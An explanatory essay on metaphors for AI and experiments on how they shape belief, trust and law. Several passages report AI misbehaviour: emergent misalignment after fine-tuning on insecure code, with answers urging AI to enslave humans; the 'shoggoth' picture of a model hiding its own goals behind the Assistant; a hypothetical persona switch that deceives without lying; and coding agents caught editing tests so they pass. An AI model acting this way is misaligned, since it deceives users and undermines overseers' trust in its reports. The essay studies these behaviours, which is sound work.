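In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. When they then asked the model about other things, it gave answers hostile to human interests about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time on a broader set. In some answers it recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security.

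Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what each example reveals about the character who wrote the code. The calculation resembles ordinary reasoning from evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model begins almost certain that its character is conscientious:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 98% | 0.1% | 12% |
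| Careless | 1% | 20% | 25% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 63% |

Each character's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that the character would add the flaw. Real training changes a model much more gradually. If the user asks for flawed code, however, all three characters would supply it, so the example is weak evidence of which one the model is playing. Marks and colleagues compare training on requested flaws to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

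If a model is a parrot, training it on bad code should produce more bad code, and it's hard to see why it would produce opinions about enslaving people. A defender of the parrot view could say that malicious code and malicious talk occur in similar places on the web. That may well be true, but "a character who does both" describes that pattern compactly and suggests new experiments. In one, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s. In another, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

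Evidence from inside the models also supports this view. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that identified a "toxic persona" feature, which became more active after training on bad examples. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters.

### The actor offstage

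Marks and colleagues point out that an actor playing Hamlet who has rent to pay could have the character call for higher pay for actors. To predict everything the actor might do on stage, the audience would have to know about his own life as well as Hamlet's.

It's far from clear that anything in a language model corresponds to the actor's own life. Shanahan and colleagues think there is role-play "all the way down". Marks and colleagues describe a similar position, in which the model is like an operating system and only the characters running on it have goals. If this is right, making the Assistant trustworthy is enough to make the system trustworthy.

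They also describe a possibility between the two, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Since Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, the user would be deceived without any character lying, and a search for dishonest characters would find nothing.

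The persona account has more trouble explaining mistakes that no human character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a coherent character and failed, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but an account that treats every inhuman act as a bad performance would be very hard to refute. They do say what would count against their account, such as a character's lines carrying hidden messages that serve the author's purposes.

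They also expect the account to describe models less well if post-training teaches them more new things. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that isn't borrowed from a character.

The word "playing" can also mislead people about harm. A stage poisoning kills nobody because the actors use a prop, but an AI agent with access to a bank account can take real money. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, a customer who has lost money this way will take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a thief.

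### Assistants, interns, companions and tools

Companies usually give the character a job. The title they choose suggests who owes what to whom:

| Image | What it leads people to expect | Who seems to be at fault | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | It does only what the user makes it do | The user, or the maker if it is defective | An agent takes steps the user did not choose |
| Assistant | It follows instructions and serves the user | The employer | The developer also sets its priorities |
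| Intern | It needs checking but learns from correction | The supervisor | Correcting it does not usually change its parameters |
| Colleague | It uses judgement and shares responsibility | Partly the colleague | Nobody can discipline it or sue it |
| Companion | It cares, keeps secrets and stays | The companion, for a betrayal | A company can read, change or withdraw it |

*The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) warns that such images can lead people to trust AI too much or use it too little. They can also affect arguments about liability. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, though the airline's rules did not allow this. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument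 in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

The airline tried to use the colleague image to escape an obligation. Calling the chatbot an assistant wouldn't have helped, since employers generally answer for what their staff do at work. Calling it a tool wouldn't have helped either, because the airline had put it on its own website. The case was sensibly decided on the basis of who had deployed the system and who had relied on it.

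Calling an AI system a "tool" helps keep attention on the people who build and use it. The word suits a spellchecker, or a chatbot that rewrites a paragraph while its user watches. It fits an agent that runs for hours less well, because a user who typed one sentence may have had no chance to stop a harmful step. A developer can then avoid responsibility by blaming that user, just as it could by blaming the machine.

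The business academic Ethan Mollick recommends treating AI as an intern, which is good advice about checking its work. But an intern who deletes the wrong folder once will probably remember the mistake, while a model will remember it only if a note about it stays in the context window or a developer retrains the model.

Of these metaphors, "companion" implies the most trust. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users described the loss of a friend. The company restored the older model for paying customers within days. The metaphor obscures the fact that a company decides whether the companion stays, a decision friends usually make themselves. A companion can also please its user too much, as the experiments on sycophancy found.

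### Shoggoths and ghosts

*The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes the neural-network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote that with large language models it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to us. If the comparison is apt, the alien's good manners and fluent English are little evidence of what it wants.

A popular drawing illustrates the same point with a shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. In his stories, another species bred shoggoths as slaves, and they turned on their makers. The drawing, which began to circulate online in late 2022, shows a huge tentacled monster holding up a small smiling mask. The monster stands for the model, and the mask stands for the polite character that post-training adds.

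Marks and colleagues interpret the masked monster as a model that has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety, since the model could stop playing the Assistant whenever the situation changed. They tested the idea informally by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model continued with what looked like the rest of a data file, much as a base model might. They saw no sign of a hidden agent using the opportunity to pursue its own plans.

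Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask a harmless probability question if it lands heads or request help with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the message, its base model usually gave the two about equal probabilities.

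So the Assistant's preferences had influenced text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, as the shoggoth metaphor suggests, or that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters, which would fit the operating-system comparison. The experiment does rule out the idea that a post-trained model is still a neutral predictor of text, but the preference it revealed was not very alien, since the Assistant is already known to dislike poisoning people.

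Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a gentler metaphor in 2025 when he said that developers are making ghosts rather than animals. Evolution gives an animal a body and survival instincts, whereas a model begins by imitating documents that people have left behind. The ghost metaphor describes a model's origins better than the alien metaphor does, because an alien would have learned nothing from us. But it obscures the number of people involved, since a ghost is usually the ghost of one person and a language model learns from the writing of many.

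### Exams written for people

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the larger family of metaphors that describe AI as a mind. These include the field's name and some of its technical vocabulary, such as "learning". In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes the name as a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and his co-authors chose in 1955 to attract funding for a summer project.

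The education researcher Neil Selwyn, who summarises Mitchell's *Science* article in *AI … Minding Our Language*, reports her concern that people who assume AI thinks like a human become more willing to let it take a human's place, for example as a counsellor. They also take its results in exams and IQ tests at face value. Her argument about exams runs roughly as follows:

1. An exam tests a sample of questions, and examiners infer a wider ability from the score.
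2. The inference works for people because they rarely have other ways to get such a score.
3. Language models do have other ways, including having seen the questions or similar ones in training.
4. The same score can therefore mean less when a model gets it.

Suppose a model has effectively seen 60 of the 100 questions in a professional exam. It answers 95 per cent of those correctly but only half of the rest, and scores 77. An employer who reads that score as they would a human candidate's will expect the model to get about three quarters of new problems right, when it will get only half right.

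An IQ score also assumes that a person who does well on one kind of puzzle will tend to do well on others. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which models did very well on verbal reasoning but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles. Averaging such results would hide the gap between them, which is the most useful finding.

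In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recommends evaluating machines with methods from the study of animals and babies, who are also unlike adult humans. Her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a panel of experts decided that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Hans had been reading people's faces to tell when to stop tapping.

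Mitchell and Martha Lewis did something similar with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on such puzzles. When Mitchell and Lewis shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did much worse.

Her group later tested three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for people. Sometimes they had instead found a rule that happened to work, based on the numbers that encoded the colours.

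This is good evidence that a right answer can come from the wrong rule, though the rule a model states isn't necessarily the one it used. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. The models have also improved. On the first version of ARC, the test that inspired these puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5 per cent. Neither that score nor Mitchell's results for o3 can answer her question about how a model gets its answers when the model is a newer one.

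### What a chess computer wants

Daniel Dennett gave the best defence of using mental terms. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to act accordingly.

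A person playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett thought that this kind of predictive success settles whether the machine really has the belief attributed to it. His view is close to the interpretationism that Lederman and Mahowald relied on.

Describing what a coding agent "wants" can also be useful. An agent that "wants to fix the bug" should leave the tests alone, but one that "wants the tests to pass" may change them, and developers have caught agents doing this. Giving the same warning without the word "wants" would take a much longer sentence.

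The intentional stance has limits, as Dennett recognised. A chess computer with a faulty chip will make moves that no desire explains. Similarly, language models have sometimes stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Attributing desires to them doesn't help predict this error, which has to be explained by how they process digits.

Mitchell and Dennett disagree less than it might seem. "Hans can add" predicted the horse's behaviour very well until Pfungst stood where Hans couldn't see him. Mitchell's controls test whether a mental description still predicts behaviour when conditions change, which is all that Dennett asked of it. Dennett also didn't think that useful mental terms made chatbots people. In a 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, he called them "counterfeit people" and wanted penalties for companies that passed them off as real ones.

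### Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

People also borrow from psychology to describe a chatbot's mistakes. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* argues that each of the usual words brings in an assumption that doesn't fit:

| Word | What it means in a person | What doesn't fit a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceiving something that isn't there | A text model perceives nothing |
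| Confabulation | Filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive | It suggests a self whose memory has failed |
| Bullshit | Talking without caring whether it is true | It suggests motives and an attitude to truth |

"Hallucination" is probably the least helpful of these metaphors. It suggests an occasional breakdown in a system that normally sees the world correctly, but a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital is using the same procedure that usually produces the correct answer, Canberra. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) treats the word as a sign of how automatically people attribute human traits to these systems.

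Shanahan and colleagues classify a model's false statements by its behaviour. The model may make something up, give false information that training stored in its parameters, or play a character who deceives. To tell these apart, they suggest asking the same question many times. Invented answers vary in meaning, while stored errors stay much the same. In their example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup keeps naming France as champions. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but it has to tell different people different things. A dishonest car dealer, for instance, will lie about a car's age only to buyers who don't know it.

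In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, and described a way to measure that variation. Their software samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they fall into five groups of two, it is ln 5, or about 1.61, and the user has reason to doubt them all. The method would miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time, such as always naming France.

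In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" is the right word for ChatGPT's output. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way. The term fits a base model fairly well, since its training takes no account of whether a text is true, but it fits less well once developers have rewarded the model for correct answers.

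But the rewards can bring the indifference back. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), point out that many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a developer who trains for high scores will get a model that guesses. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and "I don't know" would score better.

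## What has been shown about the effect of metaphors on belief, use and policy

Melanie Mitchell fears that people who think of AI as a mind will let it take a human's place, and Maria Farrell fears that people who hear "ecosystem" will overlook the company that owns it. Both claims are about how metaphors affect people, so researchers can test them by giving people different metaphors and comparing how they then think or act. Psychologists were running such experiments about crime a decade before ChatGPT.

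### Crime as a beast or a virus

In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people to read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison and to say what the city should do. Some read that crime was a beast ravaging Addison and others that it was a virus, but the crime figures were the same. Of those who read "beast", 71 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". This gap was wider than the one between Republicans and Democrats. When asked which part of the report had influenced them, most people cited the crime figures and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

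In one version, the metaphor came at the end of the report and had no effect. Metaphors therefore seem to work by organising the facts that come after them. This fits Gentner's account of analogy, in which people take relations from the source of the analogy and apply them to the thing being described. Hunters catch a beast and doctors look for the cause of an infection, so each metaphor suggests a different response.

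Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers could not reproduce the result in four experiments published in 2014. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their preferences before they read it. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about the listed measures had changed since their study, so the old scoring no longer worked. With updated scoring, they found the effect again.

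A small true effect would explain much of this disagreement. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found an average correlation of about 0.07 between metaphor and persuasion. If half of all readers agree with a message overall, that correlation means roughly 53.5 per cent agree with the metaphorical version and 46.5 per cent with the literal one. This gap is 7 percentage points, compared with the 17 that Thibodeau and Boroditsky found.

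An experiment needs about 130 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 17 points, and about 800 for a gap of 7 points. Most experiments on metaphor are much smaller than that, so if the typical effect is near the pooled average, many of them will fail to detect it. Those that do detect it will tend to overestimate it, because in a small sample only a large gap can be distinguished from chance.

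The kind of metaphor may also matter. In *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong compared news items with novel metaphors, conventional metaphors or literal wording in three experiments with 331, 301 and 608 people. Novel metaphors raised readers' ratings of the text's cognitive qualities, and those ratings affected how they judged the proposed policy. Because this effect is indirect and many AI metaphors are no longer novel, the results may not carry over to AI.

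### Twelve thousand descriptions of AI

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Myra Cheng and her colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to give a metaphor for AI. They collected more than 12,000 metaphors and sorted them into 20 dominant ones. The leading three were tool, brain and thief, according to AIhub's account of a workshop where Cheng presented the work. The researchers then used a language model to help score the metaphors for human-likeness, warmth and competence.

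According to the 2025 preprint, human-likeness rose by 34 per cent over the period and warmth by 41 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that "computer" and "search engine" had become less common and "friend", "god", "teacher" and "assistant" more common. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely than others to choose human-like metaphors.

The metaphors also predicted attitudes. Together with the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence, they accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 per cent in their willingness to adopt it. That is a lot for a single open question, and it suggests that asking for a metaphor is a good way to find out what someone thinks of AI.

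A correlation between choosing a friendly metaphor for AI and trusting AI doesn't show that the metaphor produced the trust. Someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it, or regular use may lead to both. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all people use chatbots regularly. Among users, 60 per cent trust AI and 40 per cent choose a friendly metaphor. Among everyone else, 20 per cent trust it and 10 per cent choose a friendly metaphor. Suppose also that the choice of metaphor makes no difference to trust within either group. Across the whole population, 52 per cent of people who choose a friendly metaphor would still trust AI, compared with 36 per cent of the rest.

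In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) had 400 Americans play a trust game, in which a player gains by handing over money only if the partner returns enough of it. They varied how warm and how competent the partner was, and whether it was a person or an AI. People trusted the AI partners less than the human ones, especially when the partner was low in warmth. Warmth therefore probably affects trust in AI, but this result doesn't show whether hearing someone call AI a friend makes it seem warm enough to matter.

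### Videos about machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave people a metaphor instead of asking them for one. They made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. The videos correspond to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.

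In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, to what extent language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Statistical analysis of the answers sorted the capacities into three groups.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After the companion video | Everyone else |
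|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness in general | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, but it didn't persuade people that a language model gets tired. Few viewers can have come away believing that a chatbot has feelings, because the average rating was still near the bottom of the scale, at 2.15 out of 7.

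The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had referred to, so viewers had inferred things they had not heard rather than only repeating what the video told them. Gentner expects analogies to work this way. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, which is harder to rule out.

The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference to the mental capacities people attributed to the models, possibly because they told viewers what they already believed. They did affect other attitudes. Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, which should worry anyone who recommends the word "tool" as a safeguard. People can evidently see more of a mind in a chatbot without trusting its answers more.

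### What people do with the answers

Nine months later Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. Each participant answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. To help them, they were shown answers from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct. Half contradicted themselves, independently of whether they were correct. For instance, one said that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

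The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to AI, but it had no detectable effect on how much they relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 per cent after the machine video, 74.4 per cent after the tool video and 75.8 per cent after no video.

One difference appeared in how participants responded to inconsistent answers. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85 per cent when Theta was consistent to 62 per cent when it contradicted itself. Among those who had watched the machine video, it fell further, from 87 to 57 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may keep people alert to its mistakes.

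That may be right, but this task couldn't show much benefit from it. Half of the self-contradictory answers were correct. If people can't tell which half, they will be right 50 per cent of the time however many they reject. Extra suspicion would help only if contradictory answers were usually wrong, as one might expect outside the laboratory. The questions were also low-stakes, and participants didn't talk with Theta. We can't tell from this experiment how a companion video would affect someone who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, or who talks to one every night.

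Doing an eight-question task with a system that often contradicted itself also undid a good part of the video's effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already done the task rated the cognitive capacities of systems like Theta at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet done it. The tool group showed a similar drop.

An older experiment found that using a system can reverse a metaphor's effect. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), people planned a trip with what they thought was an AI travel assistant but was actually a hidden person, who didn't know which metaphor the participant had seen. The researchers had already tested how warm and competent each metaphor seemed. People saw a "young student", for example, as more competent than a "middle schooler".

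People who had not yet used the assistant were more inclined to try it if the metaphor suggested competence and warmth. But people who had used it rated it better, and were more willing to adopt it, if the metaphor had suggested low competence. The performance was equally human in every case, so they probably judged it against what they had expected. A company that calls its product an expert may therefore gain customers and then lose them. The study predates ChatGPT, when people had much less experience of talking to capable software, and a modern user's expectations may depend less on the label.

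### The same facts with different verbs

People encounter most metaphors for AI as ordinary verbs in news stories rather than in videos about what AI is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested those verbs in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published explanatory articles about language models and recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube, into two versions each. Where one version says that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other says that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

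Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, leaving 815 participants, all living in the United States. A separate group of 97 read unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that something has no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

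BF₁₀ = P(data | there is an effect) / P(data | there is no effect)

A value of 3 means that the data are three times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Someone who initially thought an effect as likely as not should then put its probability at 75 per cent. A value of one third is equally strong evidence against an effect, and values near 1 barely favour either hypothesis.

With the two technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect of human-like wording, and the last was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven measures favoured no effect and five were inconclusive, including how much responsibility the AI bears and whether people will lose control of it. The remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect. With 13 measures, one such result could easily be due to chance.

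The articles about danger did change opinions. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society and about 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. Part of the change in confidence could come from the questions, because people answered different ones about safety testing before and after reading. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two wordings, since both groups answered the same questions at each stage.

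Hou and colleagues also tested whether people picked up human-like language from the articles by asking them to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. For the articles on language models, the data were about 18 times more probable if the wording made no difference than if it did. People who read about danger used somewhat more human-like language afterwards, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is weak evidence by the usual standards, although Hou and colleagues call it strong.

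The human-like version of an article called recommendation systems "smart engines" that predict what people will want. The other version described algorithms that companies use to make predictions. This change did not affect how much responsibility readers assigned to developers, even though it mentioned the companies behind the systems, as critics of human-like language ask writers to do.

Hou and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 study by Nanna Inie and others, in which human-like descriptions of AI products had no overall effect on trust. Hou and colleagues also stress that an effect could be too small to detect with 815 participants, or could build up over years. Participants in 2026 had presumably already read a great deal about AI that "thinks" and "learns", and eight pages of careful prose may not be enough to undo that influence.

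### Blaming Dr. AI

Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor found an effect of wording in 2025. Their participants read a short story in which a system called Dr. AI gives patients dangerous health advice. The grammar presented the AI either as an agent that acts or as an instrument that the company used. Participants then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

People with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the story presented it as the agent, but people with more experience did not. The p-value for the difference among inexperienced people was about 0.03, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred if the wording had no effect. One modest result from one story does not establish how wording affects blame, and a larger replication could easily find a smaller effect.

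The result is compatible with Hou and colleagues' finding. Petersen and Almor changed the description of an accident and then asked who was to blame for it, whereas Hou and colleagues changed the wording of general articles and then asked about other incidents, described the same way to everyone. A reader might well blame an AI in a story that describes it as the culprit, and then judge the next story on its own facts.

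### Why the experiments disagree

These findings seem to conflict largely because the metaphors differed in how much they helped people answer the questions they were asked. Calling crime a "beast" suggests what to do about it, which is what Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked. The companion video described what kind of thing a language model is, and Chen and colleagues asked about that. But the verb "think" in an explanatory article barely helps a reader decide whether safety tests work. Many readers may also treat it as a dead metaphor, as engineers treat "neural network", and infer nothing from it.

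This account could be tested. If Hou and colleagues had asked their readers whether language models have intentions, human-like wording might have raised the ratings, though probably by less than the video did. The companion video might have little effect on opinions about jobs or safety. Neither team asked the other's questions, so both predictions are still guesses.

The difference between belief and behaviour is better supported, because Chen and colleagues measured both in the same people. Their video presenting language models as companions reliably changed what people said about the models' minds but not how much they relied on the models overall. Behaviour has more competing causes, since someone deciding whether to accept an answer can also look at the answer itself. A contradiction in the answer had a far larger effect than any of the videos.

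Experience also seems to weaken a metaphor's effect, as in the travel experiment and the results for Dr. AI. If so, metaphors should matter most for people who are new to AI and for uses where they can't check the results. That would include most voters thinking about systems they have never used.

All these experiments expose people to one metaphor once, so the effects they measure could be smaller or larger than those in everyday life. Repetition could make a small effect grow. But outside an experiment, people hear AI called a tool, a brain and a thief, sometimes in the same week, and the effects may partly cancel out. A study that followed people for a year, with different groups reading different coverage, would be expensive, but we would learn more from it than from another single-session experiment.

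### From metaphor to law

Lawmakers make decisions about AI for everyone else, so a metaphor that influenced only a few hundred of them could still matter a great deal. The evidence of influence on policy consists mainly of documents. Maas's 2023 review, which lists 55 analogies, groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for, or what effects it has. He argues that an analogy can affect what engineers try to build and how researchers study the consequences. Later, it can affect which problems regulators take up, how policymakers see their options, and how legislatures and courts respond.

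People have compared AI to nuclear weapons while governments are deciding what kind of problem it poses. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Days later, leaders of OpenAI said the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The nuclear analogy offered an existing institution to copy as well as a sense of danger. It also implied that inspectors could track AI models as they track uranium, which may not be true. Uranium can be tracked because it is scarce and hard to process, whereas anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them like any other file. People who liked the proposal might still have reached it without the comparison to nuclear weapons, since governments also license drugs and aircraft.

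The European Parliament put a metaphor into an official text and later rejected the idea behind it. In February 2017 it passed a resolution on robots that opened with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. Among other things, Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission didn't take it up, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its duties on the companies and organisations that supply and use the systems.

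The proposal for electronic personhood reached a European Parliament resolution in 2017 but did not survive the objections to it, so it does not show that personifying robots changes the law. It is also uncertain whether the metaphor got the proposal into the resolution, because the members of the Parliament had a practical reason for it. They worried that nobody would be liable when a robot that learned from experience caused harm, and electronic personhood was one of several remedies they listed.

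Court judgments are better evidence, because judges have to give reasons that anyone can read. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US government argued that police could search the data on an arrested person's phone because this was no different from searching the person's pockets. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this was like treating a ride on horseback as no different from a flight to the moon. The Court rejected the comparison because a phone holds so much more than a pocket, and it required a warrant.

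A judgment still can't show that the comparison caused the decision. Judges may settle on a result and then look for an analogy that supports it. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching schoolchildren, but each ruled that the training in his case was lawful, though for different reasons.

Another weakness of collections of cases is that people notice the metaphors that seem to have worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawmakers use a striking metaphor in 200 debates and it has no influence, but the final law happens to fit it in 40 of them. A reviewer looking for examples of influence will find 40 apparent ones. To see that the metaphor made no difference, the reviewer would also have to count the other 160 debates and compare all 200 with debates in which nobody used it.

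Dated drafts and minutes could provide better evidence of whether a metaphor shaped a policy. If the metaphor first appears in them after officials have settled the main provisions, it can't have produced those provisions. Researchers could also give legislative staff the same briefing with different metaphors and compare their recommendations, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did using a report about an imaginary city. Staff who know the subject well might be much harder to influence than the public, if Petersen and Almor's result about experience applies to them.

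## The case for treating every metaphor as provisional

Experiments can show whether a metaphor changes people's minds, but not whether people should use it. One view is that they should use any metaphor for AI only provisionally, for these reasons:

1. A metaphor matches its target only in part. Kūlis, in *Lost in Translation*, points out that a complete match would make the two things identical, which would leave no metaphor.
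2. Which part matters depends on the question. The library metaphor helps a reader who wants to know where a paragraph came from, but not an engineer who wants to know which files an agent can delete.
3. AI systems change faster than the metaphors for them. People still call chatbots oracles, although developers now use the same models as agents that send messages and run programs.
4. People who take a metaphor literally will sometimes draw a conclusion from a part that doesn't match, and they won't notice.

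If all this is true, people should state what they are using a metaphor for and stop using it for that purpose when predictions based on it fail.

The claim that taking a metaphor literally is dangerous is the most debatable of these, because people often see where a comparison stops. Kūlis mentions the old comparison of the human body to a steam engine, which doesn't mean that people should eat coal. Nobody thinks it does, because everyone already knows what people eat. AI users often lack such knowledge about AI. A manager who expects an agent to remember a correction, as an intern would, may learn otherwise only when the agent repeats the error.

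### Falsework

West and Travis (1991), in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the idea that the mind is a computer as a "falsework", the temporary frame that builders put under a stone arch and remove once the arch can support itself. The word appears only in their subtitle, but it suits their argument that AI researchers used the metaphor to build their field and then mistook it for a permanent part of the structure.

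West and Travis drew on the philosopher Earl MacCormac, who treated a metaphor as a set of paired features and measured its strength by the proportion of pairs that match. As people learn more about both things, they find more pairs. If most of the new pairs differ, the metaphor should fade. If most match, it may become a literal description, justified by the evidence. But people can also start to take a metaphor literally just because everyone repeats it. West and Travis called such a metaphor a paraphor.

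West and Travis thought the differences between minds and computers should have ended the comparison by 1991. Computers, for example, were excellent at arithmetic and bad at handling ambiguity, while minds were the opposite. The metaphor survived partly because it had led to useful technology, but they also gave two less reassuring explanations.

The comparison between computers and minds has changed direction. Engineers first described computers in mental terms, such as "memory", because computers were new and everyone thought they knew what a mind was. By the late 1950s computers were familiar, and researchers began to describe the mind as a computer. The fact that both had a "memory" then looked like a discovery, although engineers had created the similarity by choosing the word.

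The other was abstraction. In an invented example, a brain and a real computer are alike in 5 of 20 features, which gives the metaphor a strength of 25 per cent. If researchers compare only an abstract mind with an abstract computer, they may have five features left, four of which match. The metaphor's strength then rises to 80 per cent although nobody has learned anything about brains.

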